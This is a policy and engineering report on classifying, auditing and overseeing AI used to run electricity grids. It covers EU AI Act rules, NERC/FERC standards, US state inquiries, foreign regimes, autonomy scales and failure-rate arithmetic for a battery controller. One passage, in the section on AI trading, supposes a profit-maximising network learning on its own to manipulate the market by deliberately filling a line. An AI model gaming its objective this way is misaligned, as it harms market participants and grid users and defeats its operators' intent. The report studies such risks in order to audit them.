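The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. Both search data from a working grid for odd patterns and pass them to people who decide what to do. The Commission may mean that only the high-risk kind concerns critical functions, but an operator who checks an anomaly on a live grid will often be checking a critical function. The operator's presence cannot be the difference either, because human involvement does not affect classification under the same draft, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

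The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings covers only false alarms. A missed warning is more dangerous, and the draft's own chapter on products counts false negatives as malfunctions. The problem for FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 was missing warnings. A better argument for the Commission's position is that relays and the N-1 rule still protect the grid when a warning fails to appear.

Elsewhere, though, the Commission treats being an extra safeguard as a reason to class a system as high-risk. A system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, and the Commission compares it to an emergency button that the bridge can function without. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is also high-risk, but one that predicts power cuts is not. This may be because contaminated water harms people more directly than a power cut does, but the Commission does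 not say so.

The exclusion of imbalance forecasts is the hardest to defend. These forecasts predict mismatches between generation and consumption, and the Commission concedes that errors in them could affect grid stability and disrupt supply. It excludes them because any harm would result indirectly, through other people's decisions. Under paragraph 1b, the only test is whether a failure would endanger health and safety, with no requirement that the harm be direct, so the final guidelines may need a different reason.

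Most of the examples fit a simpler rule, that a system is high-risk if it acts on equipment itself. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic flow is not. The rule would generally exclude autonomy levels 0 and 1 and include levels 3 and 4 where an error could hurt someone. The included anomaly detection and the sewage forecast do not fit this rule, so an auditor can use it for a first sorting but not for a final answer.

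### Classifying the battery network

The provider classifies the system, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose comes from the instructions, sales material and technical documents together. The network meets the purpose test for high-risk systems if the provider's brochure promises to protect the line from overload, but probably does not if every document describes only cheaper use of the line. A disclaimer in the contract does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the high-risk use.

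The failure test is harder to avoid because it can cover AI that has no safety function. In its chapter on products, the European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency. This AI is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort and financial loss.

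The battery network resembles the gas tuner. If it overloads the line, the sagging conductor can start a fire or electrocute somebody. A blackout can also cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home. The vendor could reply that the draft requires more than a theoretical danger, and that operators and relays would normally intervene first. That argument is weaker when nobody supervises the system from one setting to the next.

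The answer would change if an independent safety limit prevented the network from overloading the line by charging the battery. The Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. The safety device itself would probably not be an AI system if it followed one fixed rule. The network could still drain the battery too early, and the utility might then have to cut off customers to protect the line.

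On the best reading, the battery network is high-risk if a critical entity runs it without an independent safety limit, and probably not high-risk if it has one. Some doubt remains because the battery cannot work without its controller, but the grid can usually work without the battery, and Recital 55 does not settle which of these facts matters. If an operator entered every setting by hand, the Commission's examples suggest the system would be excluded, even though human involvement does not affect classification under the draft.

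A vendor could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the software into parts. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some listed systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, and a vendor might claim this exemption for a demand forecast that feeds the controller. The law firm William Fry reports that the draft treats modules as one system if they combine to influence a high-risk decision. An auditor of the battery should therefore also examine the forecast, although the same forecast would fall outside the high-risk rules if it were shown on a control-room screen instead.

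### Duties and self-assessment

A provider of a high-risk system has to meet the requirements below before selling it or putting it into use.

| Requirement | What it means for the battery network |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how a bad setting could overload the line, and reduce the risk |
| Data governance | Show that the training data suit the task, including very hot days |
| Technical documentation | Describe the design, the tests and the known limits |
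| Logging | Record events automatically so that others can trace a bad setting |
| Instructions for use | Tell the utility how accurate the network is and when it may fail |
| Human oversight | Give staff the means to understand the network and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Show that it copes with errors, faulty readings and attacks |
| Quality management and monitoring | Control changes, and collect data on performance in service |

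The utility, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. A utility that builds its own network for its own battery is both provider and deployer. Eurelectric asked the Commission in 2025 to confirm this and to clarify terms such as "input data" and "substantial modification". A utility can also become the provider of a system it bought if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes an ordinary one for a high-risk use.

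None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold like the 100 MW limit. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to propose what that means for its product. The Act also does not require formal verification, though a proof that the network never triggers charging when demand is above a certain level would be strong evidence of robustness.

The amendment partly addresses the problem of access to vendors' records. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will give. If a utility becomes the provider by changing a system's purpose, the original vendor must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk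 one. A utility that expects to adapt a system it buys should look for such a clause before signing.

Nobody outside the provider has to examine the battery network before it starts operating. Under Article 43(2), providers of infrastructure systems follow Annex VI, an internal control procedure that involves no notified body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match what the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

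The 2026 amendment rewrote the neighbouring paragraph on products but left Article 43(2) unchanged. The amendment's new list of codes defines what notified bodies may assess. It covers AI in regulated products and biometric systems but has no code for electricity infrastructure. The one exception is a system on the Annex III list that also falls under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I. Its provider follows the procedure in that product law, which may involve a notified body.

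The EU has thus chosen self-assessment even for systems at level 4. Authorities can later demand the documents and impose fines, so a careless provider takes some risk, but they may not check until after an accident. Under Article 43(6), the Commission could change this without new legislation by requiring assessment by notified bodies for the remaining uses in Annex III, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

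Reports of accidents may not reach the AI authorities either. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that energy companies already have to report disruptions of essential services within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Under the draft guidance, they would report separately under the AI Act only if the incident violated fundamental rights. A blackout caused by the battery network would be recorded as a blackout, and the body that supervises AI might never learn that a neural network was involved unless the authorities share their files.

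### Dates and systems already in use

The duties for infrastructure systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance.

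Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Publicly owned utilities therefore need to find out whether they count as public authorities.

The exemption applies to the type and model, not to each unit. If the vendor lawfully sells one battery controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. The other 49 buyers in the fifty-battery example could install theirs in 2029 and still be exempt. For neural networks, much will depend on how much retraining counts as a significant change. The rule spares utilities from replacing equipment that works, but it also gives vendors a reason to sell early and then leave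 the design unchanged, even where a better version exists.

The supporting documents were still incomplete in the second half of 2026. The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July, the Commission's service desk still described them as drafts in early September, and the Florence School expected the final version by the end of the year. Harmonised standards matter even more than the guidelines, because if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. These standards were also delayed, according to the July amendment. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems in service, three months before the duties begin. Providers should check the EU's Official Journal for published standards before they design an assessment around drafts.

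### Whether the definition is too narrow

Critics who addressed the Commission and the legislators disagreed about whether the Act covered too much or too little. Eurelectric wanted it to exclude supporting algorithms. According to the Florence School, other stakeholders and researchers have often called the definition of a safety component too narrow, because it may exempt promising uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' consumption to other hours. A program that controls thousands of car chargers could move as much load as the fifty batteries, but its provider might describe it as a convenience rather than a safety component.

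The legislators changed the definition because, according to the amendment's preamble, the old one did not let providers tell whether their systems were safety components and risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. For products, the Commission's draft similarly aims to avoid unnecessary burdens on low-risk AI. The complaint about clarity was fair, but the new text only partly resolves it, as the two anomaly detectors show.

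A wider definition is still possible. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the high-risk list, records that many member states saw no need for changes and generally thought amendments premature. To add a use, the Commission must show that its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is nevertheless monitoring proposals to extend the infrastructure entry to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That wording would suit electricity better, because a grid can fail without any single component looking dangerous.

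Excluding most forecasting tools from the full high-risk duties is sensible, because assessments are expensive and few people can carry them out. But the Act does not require utilities even to list the tools they exclude, so European authorities will have no routine way under the Act to find a misclassified system or to notice that many utilities rely on the same forecast.

Liability law does not fill the gap, especially for utilities. The Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's extended rules on defective products, which apply to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, do not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the battery network made the line sag and someone was hurt, that person could sue the vendor by showing that a defect in the software caused the injury, without proving fault. The utility would have to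 rely on its contract and on national law to recover the cost of a ruined conductor and a damaged transformer.

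## Which systems the law covers in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no federal law that classifies utility AI by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. It does require outside audits, which the EU chose not to require for the battery network. Since 2007, companies on the high-voltage grid have had to let auditors check whether they follow NERC's reliability standards, which now include the CIP standards on cybersecurity. These audits cover AI only where it interacts with equipment or information that the standards already protect, so an auditor has to start with the equipment and then ask about the software.

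### Who writes and enforces the American standards

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 put FERC, the federal energy regulator, in charge of these standards. NERC drafts them, but FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject. Six regional entities carry out most of the audits for NERC.

FERC also audits a few companies directly. According to FERC (2025), it has done CIP audits every year since this programme began in fiscal year 2016. The audits are confidential, but FERC's staff publish general lessons each autumn without naming companies. The 2025 lessons referred to five standards, which cover how companies rate their systems, manage security, vet and train staff, handle physical security and control changes, but not whether a program makes good decisions.

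The 2005 Act excludes local distribution, and all of Alaska and Hawaii, from the federal standards. State regulators, rather than federal ones, therefore oversee smart-meter chips, models that predict which neighbourhood transformers will fail, and most software that reroutes power around local faults.

In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads", meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by the end of the year. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, as saying that these facilities can change their demand almost instantly and so threaten voltage stability. The order concerns the electricity that AI consumes and does not apply to neural networks that help to run the grid. But it turned NERC's voluntary timetable into a legal requirement, which shows how quickly FERC can act, and FERC could do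 the same for AI in control rooms if it saw a need. NERC has approached that subject mainly as an opportunity. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the Department of Energy after an executive order of October 2023, concentrates on how AI could support reliability.

### How CIP-002 rates a system

CIP-002 determines how many of the other cybersecurity standards apply. Each company lists the devices whose loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the bulk electric system needs to run reliably. It groups them into systems and gives each system one of three ratings.

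| Rating | Typical systems | What the CIP standards require |
|---|---|---|
| High | Main control centres of the largest grid operators | The full set of protections |
| Medium | Power plants of 1,500 MW or more, 500 kV substations, and control centres for at least 1,500 MW of generation | Most of the full set |
| Low | Everything else on the bulk electric system | A short list of basic protections |

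Companies in the United States classify their own systems, as in Europe, but US auditors check the result. The rating depends on what the system controls, so a neural network and a fixed program on the same control-room computer get the same rating. ERCOT's day-ahead forecasts would usually fail the 15-minute test, but software that feeds line ratings straight into the control room might pass it. A company also cannot exclude a device because it has backup equipment, since the definition disregards redundancy. The European Commission does take backup into account for outage warnings.

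The battery's neural network sends a setting every five minutes, so it could easily do harm within 15 minutes, but the battery is too small for the CIP standards to apply. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, explains that most solar, wind and battery plants count as part of the bulk electric system only if they total more than 75 MVA at a common connection point of at least 100 kV. (A megavolt-ampere, or MVA, measures the capacity of electrical equipment and is close to a megawatt here.) A 20 MW battery is far below that threshold. Its owner may still have to register with NERC, which now has a category for smaller plants of at least 20 MVA connected at 60 kV or above. Owners in that category must meet some reliability standards but not the CIP standards, so a CIP auditor would have no reason to look at the neural network.

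Even if all fifty batteries in the earlier example counted, they would total 1,000 MW, so a control centre running them would fall below the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium rating. The threshold is based on generating capacity, which for batteries is only half the swing that a faulty update could cause.

FERC's staff found a similar problem at larger companies in their 2026 audits. Several generator operators had each rated their own systems as low impact. In two arrangements, a parent company or contractor monitored and controlled several operators' generation from a single control centre, and the combined capacity met the criteria for medium impact. None of the operators had considered the total. FERC did not blame AI for this, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out, but a vendor that ran one model across many sites could create the same problem.

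The auditors also found plants that nobody had rated. Some owners of new solar, wind or battery plants had begun selling power above the threshold before they registered with NERC, often because they planned to wait until every phase of the project was complete. One had done so for more than a year. Until the owner registered, an AI controller at such a plant would in practice have run without any CIP obligations, even if the law required them.

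These gaps matter more as the grid changes. A NERC review of the CIP standards (2026) concluded that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance electricity now falls outside the medium and high ratings. The strictest audits therefore do not cover most of the equipment that AI might control.

FERC has begun to strengthen the bottom tier. In March 2026 it approved CIP-003-11, which requires password protections for remote users of low-impact systems and the detection of intrusions into them. FERC wanted to reduce the risk that attackers compromise these systems (FERC, 2026), and T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* adds that the concern was coordinated attacks on many of them. This partly addresses GAO's criticism of the thresholds. On the same day FERC approved a new version of CIP-002 with a revised definition of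 a control centre, which might help auditors with shared control. It also approved 11 updated standards that make it easier to run several virtual computers on one machine. None of these changes requires a utility to test an AI model.

### AI tools with access to grid systems

The clearest federal statement on AI in the CIP audits is in the report that FERC's staff released on 13 October 2026. The report covers audits of several companies in the year to the end of September, and one of its three lessons concerns what it calls "super intelligence" tools. Its examples, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, are ordinary office assistants. According to Ampyx Cyber, the auditors found such tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards protect. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access in different ways.

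FERC's staff tied the lesson to three requirements of CIP-004-7, the standard on personnel and training.

| Requirement | What it demands | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | Approve access to systems according to need, and review it regularly | Somebody must have approved the assistant's account and know what it can reach |
| R5 | Remove access promptly when a person leaves or no longer needs it | Somebody must close the account when the project or contract ends |
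| R6 | Control access to sensitive information about the systems | An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot may be giving it to the vendor |

CIP-004 is an awkward fit for AI because it is about people. It requires a criminal record check and regular security training, neither of which makes sense for software. Some in the industry have suggested treating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as if they had passed these checks. A contributor to Energy Central objects that nobody can definitively audit a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When a fault appears in such a model, its supplier can add a control against it but cannot be sure that a slightly different version will not appear. The contributor concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk electric system.

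That conclusion requires more certainty about software than CIP-004 requires about people, since a clean record and a training course do not guarantee good conduct either. But there is a good reason to keep separate rules for people and software. A utility can limit a program's permissions much more tightly than an employee's, for instance by letting it read measurements but not send commands, and checking those limits is more useful than applying a training requirement to a program. The objection is also weak for the battery network, which is small, does one job and produces one number that a separate device can check.

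A second difficulty is that an assistant can gain new abilities after the utility approves it, when the vendor adds features or replaces the underlying model. This makes CIP-010, the standard on changes to systems, relevant. The 2026 report did not create a new standard for AI.

A company can satisfy all these requirements and still run a bad model. If the battery were large enough for CIP-004 to apply, an auditor would ask who could log in to the controller and who had approved their access, but would not have to ask whether the network keeps the line at or below 100 MW.

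### Rules on how operators run the grid

NERC's operating standards come closer to addressing that question. They require transmission operators to keep the grid within its limits and to reassess its condition at least every 30 minutes, whatever software they use. One of them, TOP-010, requires a monitor that tells operators when their alarm software has failed, which FirstEnergy's staff lacked in 2003. It also requires a procedure for addressing the quality of the analysis used in the assessments. If an operator replaced part of that analysis with a neural network, an auditor could ask how the operator knew the results were good enough.

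These standards cover new technology without needing a definition of AI, but they leave the operator to decide whether a neural network is good enough. No NERC standard sets out how to test a neural network or what error rate is acceptable. An operator might compare the network with the conventional calculation on a thousand ordinary days and never test it on the hottest day.

The electricity industry has started to write its own criteria. In August 2026 EPRI (2026), an industry research institute, announced a joint project called SAFERai.power with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. The project is meant to produce a list of ways AI can fail, templates for the evidence that vendors and utilities should keep, and a free assessment tool whose requirements depend on how the AI is used. The framework will include levels of autonomy, which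 CIP-002 does not cover. Participation is voluntary, and so far these are plans. But if the project produces usable criteria, regulators could adopt them much faster than they could write their own, and auditors would have something specific to check against, which they now lack.

### AI that trades electricity

FERC also polices the wholesale markets, where it has gone further in recommending audits of AI. Its Office of Enforcement published guidance in its annual report on 19 November 2026. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), the office recommended that companies using AI for trading routinely back-test and audit the strategies the AI generates. Back-testing means running a strategy on historical market data to see how it would have performed.

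The main concern is market manipulation. Suppose the battery's owner trains a different network to earn as much money as possible, and also holds a contract that pays out whenever the line is full. The network could learn to charge the battery at busy times, losing a little on each purchase but gaining more from the contract, even though nobody had told it to fill the line. A back-test would show when the repeated losses occurred, and an auditor could compare those hours with the payments from the contract.

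FERC says the company remains responsible even if the AI chose the trades. Because manipulation depends on intent, the guidance treats how people train and monitor the AI as critical evidence. It advises companies to keep the prompts and instructions they used, which a five-year rule on trading records may already cover. It also suggests training models on past enforcement cases to avoid manipulation, although a model trained this way would presumably recognise old schemes better than new ones.

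The guidance is a recommendation, so FERC cannot penalise a trader simply for skipping the audit. But Baker Botts expects that ignoring the guidance could count against a company in an investigation, which gives careful traders a strong reason to follow it. The audit is about honest trading, though, and a battery whose trades were honest could still overload the line.

### State regulators and legislatures

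States regulate the local networks and retail companies that federal standards leave out. New York has imposed the firmest requirement so far, ordering twice-yearly reports, the first of which were due in mid-November. The inquiry covers gas and water as well as electricity, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Officials told WXXI News that they would look at the kinds of AI in use, such as machine learning or generative AI, and that their concerns included misconfigured models and fabricated information. National Grid said it would supply the inventory.

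The type of AI alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. A generative model that drafts letters to customers is less dangerous than an older neural network that controls a battery. The reports will be most useful if they also state what each system can do without human involvement. Coverage may also be incomplete, because the commission does not regulate the New York Power Authority, a state body that uses AI to analyse drone data, in the way it regulates private utilities.

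In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator to investigate how utilities use AI. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), they want details of each system, including how much human oversight it has, which rules govern it and which outside vendors are involved, and they asked specifically about metering and power plant maintenance. With those answers, a regulator could assign most systems an autonomy level and see which vendors serve several utilities. The petition is based partly on public statements by two utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, about adopting AI (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). It does not itself oblige any utility to answer. Arizona has opened its own inquiry.

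Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 (SB 212) mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A plan the company has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

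The Montana Act imposes a light duty. The company writes the policy after it deploys the system, and does not have to submit it to a regulator or let an outsider check it. The battery's owner could comply by describing the risk of overload and naming the person who handles alarms, though federal law requires even less for a battery this small.

California's SB 833, a bill that did not become law in 2025, was much stricter but covered a narrower group. It would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI in real time and approve its actions beforehand. For a system like the battery network, it would have replaced level 4 with level 2, and an operator would have had to approve 288 settings a day. Operators would be unlikely to examine each one properly. An independent safety limit would protect the line more reliably, including at night.

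### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea comes closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed field, one of which is energy supply. The business that provides such a system must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible. It should also try to assess the system's effects on people's rights and to obtain outside certification, but neither is a condition for selling the product.

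The battery's vendor would probably have these duties in South Korea, because an overloaded line can injure people. It is less clear whether the utility would, because the Act distinguishes businesses that offer AI products or services from those that only use them, and a utility that bought the network to run its own battery might count only as a user. The Act's administrative fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would barely change *U*, the utility's own share of the loss in the earlier calculation.

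Britain relies on guidance and existing law. Ofgem's May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills, but creates no new obligations. The country's 2018 cybersecurity regulations require important energy companies to protect their systems and give Ofgem powers to inspect them. For electricity networks, the usual threshold is the potential to cut off more than 250,000 customers. The regulations would generally cover a local network company but not the battery's owner.

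In November 2025 the British government proposed extending those regulations to companies that can remotely control 300 MW or more of demand through smart appliances, such as car chargers. This is a sensible way to cover a vendor with many sites, because the threshold applies to the total demand the vendor can control. American rules have no equivalent for small devices on local networks, so a company that controlled 300 MW of car chargers in the United States could remain outside the CIP standards.

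China's best-known AI rules mostly do not apply to grid control. The 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they exclude tools that a grid company uses only internally. The relevant rules originated earlier and concern cybersecurity. Operators of critical information infrastructure, which includes energy, must test their security and assess risks at least once a year, either themselves or through an outside firm. A separate system of five protection levels also requires a licensed body to test important networks regularly.

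China's rules for the computers that monitor and control its power system, revised with effect from January 2025, require companies to isolate their control networks from their office networks. An AI model that sends commands to equipment therefore has to run inside the isolated control network and cannot depend on a public cloud service. This blocks some attacks and some careless uses of chatbots. Like the American standards, however, the rules do not address poor decisions by a model inside that network.

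### Who must report, assess and submit to audit

The table lists the binding duties as they would apply to electricity. It leaves out recommendations, such as FERC's guidance for traders and Ofgem's guidance on the ethical use of AI.

| Duty | United States | European Union | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the use of AI | Utilities in New York, twice a year | Providers of high-risk systems, in national registers, from December 2027 | None specific to utilities in South Korea, Britain or China |
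| Assess the AI or its risks | Companies in Montana whose AI controls critical infrastructure | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers of high-impact AI in South Korea; in China, energy operators, for cybersecurity only |
| Submit to an outside audit | Companies on the bulk electric system, for reliability and cybersecurity but not for the quality of their AI | Nobody under the AI Act, for most grid systems | In China, operators of important networks, for cybersecurity; in Britain, larger energy companies if Ofgem inspects them |
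| Prove mathematically that the AI is safe | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

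## Setting the depth of audit by autonomy and consequence

None of these laws specifies how much work an auditor should do on a particular system. A utility may run dozens of AI tools, and few auditors understand both neural networks and power equipment, so somebody has to decide which tools need weeks of work and which need only a line in a register. A common proposal is to examine a system more closely when people are less involved in its actions. Autonomy matters, but an auditor also needs to estimate how many errors will get through and how much damage each could do.

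### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. They thought fully autonomous vehicles were still out of reach, and used ten levels to describe designers' options. At level 1 a person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At levels 7 to 10 it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much the person learns afterwards.

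That last distinction is useful for the battery. A network can act alone whether it reports every setting to the control room or none, but an operator can override it in time only if it reports them.

The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so they are a poor fit for tools that only supply information. FirstEnergy's alarm software made no decisions, yet its failure left operators unaware of the grid's condition. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, where they rated automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On their model, the alarm software was highly automated in the first two stages and not at all in the others. They also warned that automation changes what people do and can create new work for them in coordinating with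 the machine.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 sets out five "notional" levels of AI autonomy to prepare the agency's staff for applications from nuclear plants. They run from no AI at Level 0 to machine decisions with no human intervention at Level 4. The plan states that higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny" but does not specify an examination for any of them. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that an agency review had found existing rules flexible enough to cover many new uses of AI.

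The commission's scale also takes some account of consequences. Level 1 is for AI that would not affect a plant's safety, security or control, while Levels 2 to 4 are for AI that could. AI that gives advice therefore counts as Level 2 if bad advice could be dangerous.

A footnote in the plan separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system acts automatically when a measurement passes a limit set by engineers. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. By this definition, a protection relay on a power line is automatic but not autonomous. It disconnects the line without anyone's approval, but an engineer can read its rule and check it. The battery network is harder to audit, both because nobody wrote down its rule and because nobody approves its settings.

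The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), uses four levels, from background analysis with no link to decisions (Level 0) to operations with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). Its draft guidance did not cover Level 3 until June 2026, when EASA opened a ten-week consultation. The table shows roughly how the three scales match the autonomy levels in the battery example.

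| Autonomy level | Sheridan and Verplank | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: informs | No clear equivalent | 1, or 2 if it could affect safety | 0 or 1 |
| 1: recommends | 2 to 4 | 1, or 2 if it could affect safety | 1 |
| 2: acts after approval | 5 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 3: acts unless stopped | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4: acts alone within set limits | 7 to 10 | 3 if a person supervises, otherwise 4 | 3 |

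EASA scales the evidence it wants with the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, as well as with the system's level. A tool needs qualification, meaning a formal demonstration that it is fit for its job, if people use its output in safety-related work without full and independent verification. It may not need qualification if somebody verifies the output that way.

### Scales made for the grid

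The electricity sector now has its own scales of AI autonomy. AI4REALNET, a research project with EU and Swiss funding, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. A paper written for the project, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways for operators and AI to share control. In the most cautious, AI gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out. In joint control, both can decide and act, and each must keep track of the other's actions. In full AI control, the software performs simple functions alone and the operator combines them. If the software develops a fault, people must be able to take back detailed control.

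Leyli-abadi and colleagues use GridOptions as their working example, a tool in the control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and offers operators several plans for preventing the overloads, with the pros and cons of each. This is a firmer example of AI at level 1 than most pilots that utilities have announced. Leyli-abadi and colleagues place the tool in the most cautious mode and would consider more autonomy only once it has sufficiently demonstrated that it is reliable, robust and explainable. An auditor would have to turn "sufficiently" into a number before anyone could use it as a test. They acknowledge that GridOptions still lacks measures of its own uncertainty and reliability.

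Idaho National Laboratory's COGNITO, a self-assessment for utilities considering AI, starts from consequence instead. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible uses into four levels according to what happens if the AI fails. At the low level, the utility loses some efficiency. At the moderate level, a failure needs a significant response but poses little direct threat to safety or supply. At the high level, a failure means long outages, damaged equipment or danger to people, and the highest level covers failures that could cascade. The workbook recommends stronger safeguards at higher levels. Its questions are also good ones for an auditor, such as whether operators can take over without restarting the system, whether the system falls back to simple rules when its outputs go out of bounds, and whether there is a backup of a different design.

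COGNITO also has a numerical score, which an auditor should use with care. The utility rates nine kinds of impact from 0 to 5 and adds them up. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium, and 31 to 45 is high. A system could score the maximum for loss of service, safety and damage to equipment, score zero for the other six, and still be rated low risk. The catalogue of uses would probably place such a system higher, but an auditor could not spot the mistake from the total alone. Basing the rating on the worst category is safer.

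### Safety integrity levels

Under IEC 61508, the standard for safety-critical electronics, engineers estimate the risk from a piece of equipment without protection, compare it with the risk they can tolerate, and add safety functions to close the gap. The battery's separate safety device would perform one such function. The standard requires a higher safety integrity level (SIL) when the gap is larger, but it has no scale of autonomy.

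| SIL | Function needed once a year or less: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to a whole safety function, including its sensors and switches, so a vendor who advertises "SIL 2 software" has not shown that the battery's safety device meets SIL 2.

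The standard also defines harm narrowly. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, explains that only injury or damage to people's health counts, whether it comes directly or through damage to property or the environment. His example is an airliner that landed hard at Quito in 2007, overran the runway and had to be scrapped, though nobody was hurt. That would count as an accident under American aviation rules, but not as a hazardous event under IEC 61508. Nor would a transformer burning out in an empty substation count as one. Utilities that borrow the SIL bands therefore have to add damaged equipment and lost supply to the list of harms.

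Ladkin also points out that the standard bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society" without specifying who decides what those are. For the battery, somebody has to choose a target, such as one overload in 100 years, and an auditor should find out who chose it and why.

### Counting the errors that get through

The failure rates in the SIL table suggest a way to compare systems at different autonomy levels:

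harmful actions a year = decisions a year × dangerous-error rate × share not caught.

The battery network makes 105,120 decisions a year. A dangerous error here is a setting that would overload the line given demand at that moment, so a bad setting on a cool night does not count. If one decision in 10,000 is a dangerous error and nothing checks the settings, the network will overload the line about 10.5 times a year. If operators caught 90% of the errors, about one a year would get through. Operators could catch that many only if the utility moved the battery network down to level 2 or 3 and they actually examined its settings. Whether they would do so needs to be tested.

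| Check on the network | Share not caught | Overloads a year, at one dangerous error in 10,000 | Error rate needed for one overload in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.5 | 1 in 10.5 million |
| Operators who catch 90% | 10% | 1.05 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| Separate device that misses 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 in 10,500 |

An unchecked network needs an error rate near 1 in 10 million to meet the target of one overload in 100 years. That target is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ overloads an hour, which falls in SIL 1, the least demanding band. At one dangerous error in 10,000, the network would cause 0.0012 overloads an hour, 120 times the most that SIL 1 allows.

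Nobody could establish a rate of 1 in 10 million by watching one battery, because the rule of thumb for failure-free records requires about 300 years without an overload. The owner needs either a mathematical proof about the network or a separate device. With the device, a network that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 comes very close to the target, as the last row of the table shows.

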